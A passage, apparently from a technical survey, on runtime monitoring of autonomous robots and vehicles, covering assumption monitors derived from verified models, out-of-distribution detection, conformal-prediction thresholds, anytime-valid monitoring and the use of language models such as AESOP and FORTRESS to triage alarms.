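In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) built such a monitor for a simulated delivery robot. At design time, they modeled the robot and its obstacles as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. The robot's automaton has the states idle, accelerate, drive, brake and stop. An obstacle's automaton sets a new speed at every move, anywhere from just above zero to a fixed maximum. They checked the model for *passive safety*, which means that no collision may happen while the robot is moving. Formally, the robot's speed must be zero whenever an obstacle is in its lane and at most one position ahead. Using the model checker UPPAAL, they confirmed that this holds in every reachable state, provided that the maximum obstacle speed assumed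 for the robot is at least as high as the real one.

The robot brakes when an obstacle comes within the distance

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + *v*<sub>max</sub>*t* + *b*,

where *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed, *t* its braking time, *v*<sub>max</sub> the assumed maximum speed of obstacles and *b* a buffer. The buffer is there because the robot learns an obstacle's position one time step late, and the team set its size by experiment.

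In the paper's example, the robot's design assumes a maximum obstacle speed of 0.2. At design time the real maximum is 0.15, so the robot brakes slightly earlier than necessary. At run time the real maximum is 0.25, and the assumption is false. Suppose the speeds are in metres per second and braking takes 2 seconds. The formula allows 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres for the obstacle's movement, but the obstacle can travel 0.5 metres. The buffer may well cover the missing 0.1 metres. The formula also has a further reserve, because a robot that slows down at a constant rate travels only half the distance *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*.

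Aniculaesei and colleagues write that the monitor detects the invalid assumption "and hence that P is violated", where *P* is the safety property. But an invalid assumption does not imply that *P* is violated. An alarm from an assumption monitor means only that the proof no longer guarantees the robot's safety. The robot may still stop in time. For example, an obstacle that is allowed to move at 0.25 may be moving at 0.1 when they meet.

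In this design the robot brakes whenever it observes a broken assumption inside its *reaction area*, a zone that can be smaller than the range of its sensors. The team kept the assumed maximum obstacle speed at 0.2 metres per second, varied the real maximum and the radius of the reaction area, and counted collisions. When the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that kept to the assumed limit. With a larger radius, it still collided if the obstacles were fast enough. Between these extremes, the monitor kept the robot safe in a wider range of environments than the original assumption covered.

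This pattern follows from the braking formula. A robot that reacts at a radius *R* stops in time, with its buffer intact, if the obstacle's real speed is at most (*R* − *b*)/*t* − *v*<sub>r</sub>. For a radius *R* of 1.2 metres, a buffer *b* of 0.2 metres, a braking time *t* of 2 seconds and a robot speed *v*<sub>r</sub> of 0.2 metres per second, the limit is 0.3 metres per second. So the monitor raises the tolerable obstacle speed from 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second, but someone still has to assume that nothing moves faster than that.

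All of this happened in a simulator, with a single lane and obstacle speeds the team chose. Simulation can be good evidence about software. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. But simulation provides no evidence about how fast obstacles move in a real hospital. The team also translated the automata into Python by hand and left out the lane changes in the verified model. They concede that such a translation needs its own verification. *From Timed Automata to Go* addresses this step by combining verified code generation from UPPAAL models with runtime monitoring.

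An ordinary monitor for the robot's requirements would have missed the broken assumption. In a dissertation on the same problem, Aniculaesei points out that such monitors cannot detect a violated assumption if nobody defined it explicitly at design time. Aniculaesei proposes writing the assumptions down during design, deriving monitors from them, and then testing those monitors along with the system.

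### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The robot's model includes assumptions about how fast obstacles move, how the brakes respond and how often the controller runs. An engineer who lists these assumptions by hand can easily forget one. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that generates the conditions to monitor from the verified model, together with a proof that they are correct.

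The running example is a water tank that holds at most *m* litres, currently contains *x*, and must not overflow. A controller chooses a flow *f* between −1 and 1 litre per second at least once every *ε* seconds. The model allows only flows up to (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. A theorem prover can show that a controller obeying this limit always keeps the level between 0 and *m*.

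One could simply monitor the level, but that alarm would come when water is already on the floor. Mitsch and Platzer also reject monitoring the *invariant*, the condition that the proof shows every control cycle to preserve. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next. They check individual steps instead. At each step the monitor tests whether the model could have produced the change from the previous measurement to the current one. In the tank this reduces to arithmetic:

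*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + *ft*,  −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*<sub>old</sub>)/*ε*,  0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*,

with both levels at least zero. The theorem prover does the hard work of finding such a formula at design time. The result may be stricter than the question it replaces but never looser, so the monitor can raise needless alarms but does not accept a step that the model cannot explain.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. Suppose that the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.5, and has a controller that runs at least once a second.

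- The *controller monitor* checks a decision before it takes effect. If the controller asks for 0.8 litres per second, the monitor discards the command, because the limit is 0.5, and substitutes an action that engineers have proved safe.
- The *model monitor* checks what the world did. After half a second at 0.5 litres per second the level should be 9.75 litres. If the sensor shows 9.85, water is coming from somewhere that the model does not include, perhaps through a faulty valve.
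- The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited error in the model. If up to 0.1 litres per second could enter unnoticed, a flow of 0.5 might bring the level to 10.1 litres within a second, so the monitor permits at most 0.4.

A model monitor can report a deviation only after it has happened, but if the prediction monitor approved the previous step, the tank is still safe when the report arrives. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes violations whose cause has no permanent physical effect, such as a wrong decision that has not yet reached the valves. A system can recover from these by fallback.

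This protection depends on the error staying within its bound. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit. The bound is itself an assumption, though a weaker one than assuming the model is perfect.

The model monitor also needs some slack, because no sensor will read exactly 9.75, but the right amount can be hard to choose. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a safety layer for a neural network that drives a simulated car. The layer was supposed to act only while the observed behaviour matched the verified model. But the simulator differed so much from this simple model that the condition would have switched the layer off in most states. The researchers therefore relaxed the model monitor to check only whether the car was inside the invariant. Used alone, that check gives less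 warning, and Mitsch and Platzer had rejected it as too late.

### One environment model for the proof and the monitor

Engineers can also introduce errors by writing one description of the environment for the proof and another for the monitor. *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2018) uses a single description for both. It models the environment as a trace expression, a notation for permitted patterns of events. The model checker Agent Java Pathfinder verifies the system against this model. If verification succeeds, a monitor compares the same model with the real environment at run time. The paper shows that this approach is feasible.

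In the hospital, a trace expression could require a door to report "open" before anybody comes through it. If a person appears while the door still reports "closed", the monitor raises an alarm, and the engineers know that the model checker never examined such a case. They did not have to decide separately which assumptions to monitor, but harmless deviations from the model also raise alarms.

A model can also make verdicts more definite. Bollig gives an example of a system in which exactly one of two events occurs, an error or a normal completion. A monitor for "no error ever occurs" could never output *true* without the model, but with it the monitor can do so as soon as it observes the completion. That verdict is wrong if the real system can complete normally and fail afterwards. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) builds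 monitors from a property and a model, and these monitors also check whether the observed run follows the model.

### Computing an assumption that is worth checking

The engineers assumed that people would approach the delivery robot at no more than 2 metres per second on a dry floor and 1.2 on a wet one. They chose the dry-floor limit by hand, but a better one can be calculated from the robot's stopping distance and its sensor's range of 5 metres. On a dry floor, the robot needs 1 + 1.5*w* metres to stop before a person who approaches at speed *w*, so it is safe up to about 2.7 metres per second. On a wet floor, it needs 1.5 + 2.5*w* metres and is safe up to 1.4 metres per second. A monitor with the engineers' limits would raise an alarm for a nurse who hurries towards the robot across a dry floor at 2.3 metres per second, although the robot would stop in time.

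The calculated limits form the *weakest* assumption, the one that excludes nothing the robot could handle. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposes that algorithms find such assumptions by analysing the system itself. He also requires that checking the assumption take little time and memory, ideally a constant amount however long the system has been running. The assumption should fail well before the safety property does, so that the system has time to react.

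In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second beside a lane of slow traffic, where any of five cars might pull out. The self-driving car needs 40 metres and 2 seconds to stop. Only two of the five cars, A and B, are within that braking distance, so the sideways speed of the other three does not matter yet. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars are at most 2 metres wide, so two cars in the middle of adjacent lanes are at least a metre apart. He calculates that the self-driving car can avoid a collision if A moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5. At 0.5 metres per second, B would close a one-metre gap in the 2 seconds that braking takes. The self-driving car checks these conditions again at every sensor reading, a few milliseconds apart.

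To make this checkable, Seshia had to weaken the requirement. The car should avoid every object, but a monitor can check only objects that the sensors detect, and only for a short time ahead. The substitution is sound if the weaker requirement implies the original one over that period, which it does here because Seshia assumes a perfect sensor that covers the whole scene. If a lorry hid a motorcycle from the sensors, the car could meet the weaker requirement and still hit the motorcycle, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

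The weakest assumption may also be too complicated to evaluate in time. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an earlier statement of the idea, accepts that designers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that is easy to monitor and easy for people to understand. Briand and Isasi Parache (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, describe a similar trade-off in a method that learns assumptions automatically. An assumption is sound if it guarantees the requirement, and informative if it covers as many safe situations as possible. Their method can favour either property. It also learns arithmetic conditions that combine several variables, which suits cases like the nurse on the wet floor, where neither the speed nor the floor is a problem alone. On an industrial model, the learned assumptions were close enough to the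 engineers' own to be useful.

### Assumptions about a neural network

In many autonomous systems, the most doubtful assumption is that the perception network is correct. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

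The team modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite state diagram, with three ranges for position and three for heading. They left the network out of the analysis and let its estimates take any value. An algorithm then worked backwards from the forbidden states and removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to them. The remaining sequences defined the weakest assumption about the network that rules out the forbidden states.

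This assumption allows many mistakes. When the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe, including one that wrongly places it in the middle. They are safe because all three make the controller turn left.

At run time, however, the monitor cannot compare the estimates with the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on the network to find that position. The team therefore computed a second assumption about the estimates alone. This works because the aircraft starts from a known position and the estimates determine the commands. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead, and the first estimate makes the controller turn right. According to the model, the aircraft is now on the right and heading right. The monitor accepts the next estimate only if it makes the controller turn left.

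The monitor had 7 states for the coarsest model and 301 for one that divided the aircraft's position into 101 ranges, compared with 92,709 states for the controller and aircraft. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the aircraft never reached a forbidden state while the monitor was in force. The team also estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated how likely the monitor was to raise an alarm. That probability approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Even an independent 1 per cent chance per step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one alarm in 100 steps. In the analysis an alarm ends the run, so an aircraft with this monitor would be safe but would eventually stop on the taxiway.

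The guarantee also assumes that the aircraft moves as modelled. If a gust of wind pushes it sideways, the commands no longer determine its position, and the monitor may accept estimates that lead the aircraft off the taxiway. Another sensor that measured the true position would help, and would also allow a more permissive monitor. The paper shows that the assumptions become more restrictive as the monitor has fewer quantities available, and that in some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is sufficient.

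### Checking predicted futures

When the fast bed comes into view at 5 metres, the monitor's alarm is correct but half a metre too late. A monitor that also uses predictions of what is likely to happen next might give more warning. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) introduces SplitLTL, a logic whose rules each consist of a condition on the past and a requirement on the future. For the delivery robot, one rule might be that if a bed has left the lift and not yet gone by, the robot must stay close to the wall until the bed has passed. The monitor checks the condition against the recorded run. If the condition holds, the monitor tests the requirement on every future that the robot's planner has predicted and discards those that fail. The planner then chooses among the rest.

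An ordinary monitor would output "?" for most such requirements, because the future is not yet known. SplitLTL can give an answer because each prediction is a finite sequence. The monitor reads the prediction backwards from its last state, so the same fast software can handle both halves of the rule. Speed matters because, as Ulus notes, a planner may generate thousands of candidates that reach up to 30 seconds ahead, each with hundreds of states. Ulus reports processing times of tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, 2,000 candidates of 300 states each take 60 milliseconds for one formula, which is more than half of a 100-millisecond control cycle.

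Ulus presents the logic and an architecture but no case study, so how much earlier a real vehicle would react is still unknown. That will depend on the predictions, which the monitor does not check. If the planner assumes that beds never exceed 2 metres per second, every candidate may pass while a faster bed approaches. A system that uses SplitLTL therefore still needs a monitor for that assumption. Proving that a manoeuvre is safe in all modelled futures, including those the planner did not predict, is a much bigger task.

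*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that large language models could supply some of the predictions. A model trained on driving logs might infer that a car is about to brake because a pedestrian is near a crossing, and a monitor could use that prediction to estimate the risk of a violation sooner. Monitors would also check the language models' outputs. The vision paper contains no experiments. Ferrando names speed as an open problem, since querying a language model may take longer than a driving decision allows.

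Ferrando also argues that the monitor remains correct even if the language model fails, because it can discard unreliable suggestions and return to ordinary verdicts. Whether this holds depends on what the suggestions are for. If a language model wrongly predicts a danger, the robot slows down unnecessarily. But Ferrando also proposes using language models to rule out future events, for instance by predicting that a certain action will not happen again. If the monitor accepts such a prediction and it is wrong, the monitor may output *true* for a property that the robot later violates. It would have had no evidence from its observations at the time that the prediction was unreliable. It seems safer to let language models add possible dangers to a monitor's calculation but never remove any.

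### Sensor error and hidden facts

Suppose now that each of the robot's speed measurements can be up to 0.3 metres per second too high or too low. A bed moving at 2.2 might then register as 1.9, and a monitor with its threshold at 2 would miss it. To catch every violation, the engineers have to lower the threshold to 1.7, but then a visitor walking at 1.5 can register as 1.8 and set off the alarm. With errors of up to *e*, anyone moving at between 2 − 2*e* and 2 can cause a false alarm, so with a less accurate sensor the engineers have to accept either more missed violations or more false alarms.

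Other facts cannot be measured directly, such as a crack in the robot's brake that no sensor picks up. Bollig's examples of diagnosis show that whether a monitor can detect such a fault, and how quickly, depends on the traces the fault leaves. If a warning light always comes on two steps after the crack, the monitor detects every crack within two steps. If the light always comes on eventually but the delay has no limit, the monitor still detects every crack, but the robot may need its brakes before then. If the readings are the same with and without a crack, no monitor can detect it. Provided that their model includes the fault, engineers can determine at design time which case applies, and they can add a sensor if detection would be too slow or impossible.

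The infectious spill does not set off any of these monitors, because none of the assumptions on the engineers' list is about infection. Statistical tests for novelty do not require such a list, because they compare what the robot perceives with its network's training data.

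## Recognising that a situation is new

Assumption monitors miss the infectious spill because their conditions can refer only to quantities that somebody has named. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such dangers without anyone having to name them. The "distribution" is which scenes occur, and how often, in the data used to train the robot's neural network. A detector scores each new input by how unlike those data it is, and raises an alarm if the score is high.

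Whether this works for the spill depends on what the detector compares with the training data. If it compares the network's label, "wet floor", the score is low because that label is common in the data. An unusual colour may raise the score if the detector compares the camera image instead.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as the known region. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the operational design domain from the part of it that the trained network covers. Their example is a network that reads traffic signs for a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the images did show. A detector that measures distance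 from the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one. It will probably miss the unlearned sign, because that image resembles the training images even though the network misreads it.

Novelty can also arrive gradually. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse with plants that slowly grow taller around a farm robot. No single image of the plants is unusual, so the detector has to compare a batch of recent images with the training data.

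### Scoring a scene by its nearest neighbours

A simple detector looks for the most similar scene in the robot's past. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text or an image, in such a way that inputs with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The engineers store the embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*<sub>N</sub> of scenes from ordinary operation. At run time the detector computes the embedding *e* of the current scene and its score

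*s*(*e*) = −max<sub>i</sub> (*e*<sub>i</sub> · *e*) / (‖*e*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*e*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The score is −1 if the store contains an exact match, and rises to −0.7 if the nearest stored scene has a cosine of 0.7. A higher score means the scene is more likely to be new. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, set so that 95 per cent of the stored scenes score below it when each is compared with the rest.

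In most of their tests the researchers used the five nearest scenes instead of one, but the choice of score made little difference. The contents of the store mattered more. The researchers concluded that the detector benefits more from the variety of ordinary things in the robot's experience than from the number of scenes.

### Unusual scenes that do not matter

A high score means that a scene is unlike the stored ones, not necessarily that it is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated self-driving car. The dangerous scenes contained objects that could trick the car, modelled on reported failures such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard. In the first test, the detector used image embeddings from a network called CLIP and a store of ordinary images from the same routes. It caught 86 per cent of the dangerous scenes and raised false alarms on 5 per cent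 of the ordinary ones. In the second, the store held only images from routes that never passed a strange object. The false-alarm rate rose to 57 per cent because the detector flagged small visual differences on streets it had no images of. The second test is more like a hospital sending its robot to a new building.

Embeddings of text can avoid this problem. If a program turns the image into a list of objects and the detector compares only the lists, the colour of a façade no longer matters. With the better of two text models, the detector caught 95 per cent of the dangerous scenes at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. However, these tests used correct object lists from the simulator. On a real robot, the list comes from another network, which may mislabel or miss objects.

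Danger can also come from familiar things. A robot may have safely passed many people and many ladders, but it could knock down a person standing on a ladder. A detector that scores objects one at a time would miss this danger because the person and the ladder are each familiar. The task matters too, since a delivery robot must avoid liquid that a cleaning robot in the same corridor is supposed to remove.

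One remedy is to count false alarms separately for different conditions. *PATCH* (2026), a paper on a monitor for robot arms, does this for undisturbed runs, irrelevant changes in the scene and obstructions that soon go away. Separate counts would reveal if a monitor with a low average false-alarm rate still stopped the arm whenever somebody moved a cup in the background. Another remedy is to predict the network's mistakes directly. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a small second model to estimate whether the network's answer is correct. This method ignores harmless changes, but it requires examples with correct answers from the new conditions.

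### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The 95 per cent threshold is a rule of thumb. Conformal prediction replaces it with a threshold that has a guarantee that holds for any network producing the scores. The procedure for a detector has four steps.

1. Collect *n* ordinary scenes that played no part in training or in the detector's store, and compute their scores. These are the calibration scores.
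2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate *α* and take the score with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. At run time, raise an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

With 999 calibration scores and an error rate of 1 per cent, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If nothing distinguishes a new ordinary scene from the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top 10, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. In general, P(*s*<sub>new</sub> ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − *α*. The engineers need at least 99 calibration scores for a 1 per cent error rate. With fewer, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of scores, and only an infinite threshold guarantees the error rate.

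The condition that nothing distinguishes the new scene from the others is formally called exchangeability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a joint probability distribution that stays the same however the samples are reordered. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. A truly new situation violates it because it comes from a different source.

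The consequences of the break depend on how engineers use the method. In a novelty detector, the guarantee still limits false alarms on ordinary scenes, but it has never ensured that a new scene will score above the threshold. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent might still miss every new situation.

Engineers also use conformal prediction to put limits on a network's errors, for instance to claim that its estimate of a car's position is within half a metre of the truth 99 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues use such limits in a proof of safety. A new situation does more harm here, because the limit is no longer guaranteed just when the network is most likely to be wrong. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the guarantees as valid for "in-distribution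 problems".

Even without any change in the source, the guarantee is only an average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that meets a 90 per cent guarantee by memorising 90 per cent of a population, yet fails on everyone it has not encountered. Reuter and colleagues try to prevent this by calibrating separately for different groups of cases. They simulated 33,300 drives of a research vehicle, most of them with weakened or failed steering and motors, to predict how far it would stray from its planned path. Group-wise calibration works for weak steering because somebody thought to include it, but a fault that nobody considered has no group to calibrate.

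### What the robust methods assume instead

Researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change between calibration and use. Each replaces exchangeability with a different condition.

Some versions of conformal prediction allow the data to change, but only in certain ways. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reviews several. Weighted methods count some calibration examples more than others, which restores the coverage guarantee if the weights correctly reflect how the data have changed. Methods for label shift assume that each class still looks the same and only its frequency has changed, as when a hospital has more wheelchairs than before. Distributionally robust methods guard against a set of possible changes, which someone must choose.

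A limit on how much conditions change lets us calculate how much a guarantee can weaken. The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If a guarantee holds with probability 0.99 before the change, it holds with probability at least 0.99 − *d* afterwards, which is 0.94 for *d* = 0.05. If the new scenes have nothing in common with the old ones, *d* is 1 and the calculation gives no guarantee. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves a result of this type and tests it with thresholds calibrated on school mathematics. Measured coverage stayed well above the lower limit even on much harder science questions. This is encouraging for the questions tested, but the proof establishes only the lower limit.

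Other versions require data from the new conditions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to estimate how much a change has weakened the guarantee, and then to restore part of it. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also uses unlabelled data, and assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed. In its experiments on standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but made the network's lists of possible answers longer. Zhou and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the change but need a small set of labelled examples from the new population.

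All of this suits a robot that moves to another hospital, where the engineers can collect a week of images before they trust it. But the spill happens once, in the next few seconds, and the engineers have no sample of such scenes and no reason to believe that the change is small.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector with the conformal threshold raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary frames (single camera images) and on 95 per cent of new ones. That sounds good, but new frames are rare. If 1 frame in 10,000 is new, a million frames divide up like this:

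| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary frames | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All frames | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. At 10 frames a second, the robot gets a false alarm about every 10 seconds. If it stopped for each one, it would hardly deliver anything, and staff who had to approve each restart would soon do so without looking.

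For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag at most about one in 10,500 ordinary frames while still catching 95 per cent of new frames. Conformal prediction can set such a threshold, given at least 10,500 calibration scenes, but the higher threshold will also make the detector miss more new scenes.

Published detectors are often far from these figures. *TRIM* (2026) tests monitors for a network that locates objects in three dimensions. When the strongest monitor was set to catch 95 per cent of the cases it should, it also raised an alarm on 76 per cent of the others. When it was set to catch only half, its false-alarm rate was still 24 per cent. The target false-alarm rate may also not hold when conditions change. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots whose networks turn images and instructions directly into movements. One monitor with a target of 5 per cent false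 alarms produced 26.5 per cent.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a detector by its false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Judging by the table, it would also help to state how often new situations are expected, because a detector with the same two rates can be useful in a chaotic environment but useless in a quiet corridor.

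### Combining evidence over time

The detector raises a false alarm every 10 seconds because it judges each frame separately. A new situation usually lasts longer than one frame, so the robot could wait for three alarms in a row. If each new situation lasts 5 seconds, or 50 frames, and 1 frame in 10,000 is new, a new situation begins about every 14 hours. If the detector's errors on successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or every 28 hours. About two thirds of the alarms would then be real, but each would come a fifth of a second later.

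But errors on successive frames are rarely independent, because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame is still there in the next. Suppose that each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The overall rate is still 1 per cent of frames, but the false alarms now come in bursts of 10 frames on average, and most bursts last at least three. The three-frame rule then leaves a false alarm about every two minutes. This may partly explain why longer windows helped so little in *TRIM*, where using 8 frames instead of 1 reduced a monitor's false-alarm rate from 83 to 77 per cent at the setting that catches 95 per cent.

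The same dependence breaks exchangeability, because the order of the frames matters. Geng and colleagues describe a common workaround that calibrates each time step separately and divides the error rate among the steps. For an error rate of 1 per cent over a trip of 100 steps, each step gets 0.01 per cent, which requires at least 9,999 calibration trips. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead treats a whole successful run as one calibration example and computes a threshold that varies over the run. The guarantee then limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm, which is more useful to a hospital because it would tolerate one false alarm in a hundred trips much more easily than one in a hundred frames.

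Both approaches need a known trip length, but anytime-valid methods can accumulate evidence for as long as the robot operates. In the usual construction, the monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor, which is above 1 when the observation is evidence against normal operation. The designers choose the factors so that the score does not grow on average during normal operation. The probability that the score ever reaches 100 during normal operation is then provably at most 1 per cent, so the monitor raises its alarm at that score.

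*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to a learned function that is supposed to keep a system within safe states. While that function is valid, the chance of an alarm during an episode stays below a limit the engineers set. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) checked such a limit in 148 simulated cases, each run 300 times, in which the environment stayed within the designers' model. The false-alarm rate was below the limit in every case. But engineers have to define "normal" as a statistical model, and the monitor accumulates evidence only of departures from that model's predictions. A robot that drives smoothly through the spill might produce no such evidence.

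Waiting for evidence also leaves the robot less time to act. *RESCUE* examines whether acting on an alarm would have helped, and estimates that for one monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 2.3 per cent, intervening would still have done more harm than good. In some tests, the period in which the robot could recover ended so early that an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

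### A fast detector and a slow language model

A human supervisor who glanced at each alarm could dismiss most of the false ones. AESOP, a design by Sinha and colleagues, gives this job to a large language model. The embedding detector described above checks every scene. When it raises an alarm, the robot sends a text description of the scene to the language model, which decides whether the robot should continue and, if not, which of several prepared fallbacks it should use, such as landing in a field.

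The first stage is much faster than the second. On a small computer of the kind drones carry, recognising the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. A reply over the network took 3.1 seconds on average from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step. A drone can crash while waiting for a reply, so the planner keeps to movements from which the drone can still reach every available fallback, which usually makes it slow down.

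The researchers tested the language models on written descriptions of air taxi scenes. Some anomalies were harmless, like a plane on a known flight path, and others called for a fallback. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo without step-by-step reasoning chose one for 97 per cent of the dangerous anomalies but also for 54 per cent of the harmless ones. If GPT-4's rates carried over to the million frames in the table, about 85 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. The share of alarms that were real would rise from about 1 to 8 per cent, but the system would miss 15 of the 100 new frames instead of 5.

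In a demonstration with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly let the landing go ahead. When another drone was standing on the landing site, the system diverted the drone to an alternative site.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning before an alarm and relies on an existing detector to raise it. During normal operation, or before the robot sets out, a language model lists general types of failure for the place, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost 16 seconds to produce this list, but the robot does not need it until there is an alarm. The system computes an embedding for each type and uses descriptions of safe scenes to calibrate how close a description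 may come to it before the system treats it as dangerous. After an alarm, the system compares embeddings, which took 0.011 seconds on a drone, and then plans a path around the dangerous areas, which took 1.28 seconds.

The researchers compared this with asking a language model about each scene directly. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe scenes classified correctly. These are the results on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction:

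| Method | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 100% | 70% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best average, but only with one of the embedding models shown, and that model reached 72 per cent on a set of boat scenes where Voyage AI reached 97. Engineers would have to know in advance which model suits their robot. The average also doesn't show how many unsafe scenes each method missed. Asking o4-mini directly caught them all, while the best version of FORTRESS missed 18 per cent. Where missing a hazard is much worse than stopping needlessly, asking o4-mini did better, but it is slower, so the robot must have time to wait.

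### Whether a language model's judgement is verification

The braking proof rests on a stated property, a model of what happens next and a list of assumptions. A language model's reply that a keyboard is harmless comes with none of these, and it might change if the same scene were phrased differently. By that standard, the reply is a classification with an error rate that researchers measured on scenes they could think of. Applying that rate to a scene nobody thought of assumes that the new scene resembles the test scenes, which is the exchangeability assumption again.

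Sinha and colleagues prove that if the language model in AESOP replies within the allowed time and chooses a fallback, the robot will reach it within a fixed number of steps without violating its physical constraints. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback the model had chosen. Neither the proof nor this result shows whether the model chose the right fallback, which the researchers write needs further analysis.

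A human operator's judgement isn't verification either, yet the traditional standards for aircraft rely on it for unforeseen dangers. That is a fair defence of using language models, which may recognise that a burning building is a bad place to land when no engineer has written a rule about it. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than those of 2024. But the comparison supports treating a language model like an operator, whose competence somebody has to test and whose mistakes the rest of the system must survive.

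The main risk in AESOP is that the language model can cancel an alarm. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 let the aircraft continue in 11 per cent of the dangerous cases, and following that advice would undo the precautions the system had just taken. Engineers could let the model choose among fallbacks but not cancel alarms. The drone would then divert even when the alarm came from a harmless unfamiliar object, such as a keyboard, so this is practical only if the fast detector rarely raises false alarms.

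FORTRESS suggests a way to connect such judgements with proof. It turns the judgement that something is dangerous into a region of fixed radius that the robot must stay out of, and a program can check whether a path does so. If the delivery robot's cameras and language model flagged the liquid on the floor, the planner could verify that a route stays at least a metre away from it. The proof would cover only the robot's distance from the liquid, and it would remain an assumption that the liquid is dangerous and that a metre is enough.

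## Proving the next manoeuvre safe in the situation at hand

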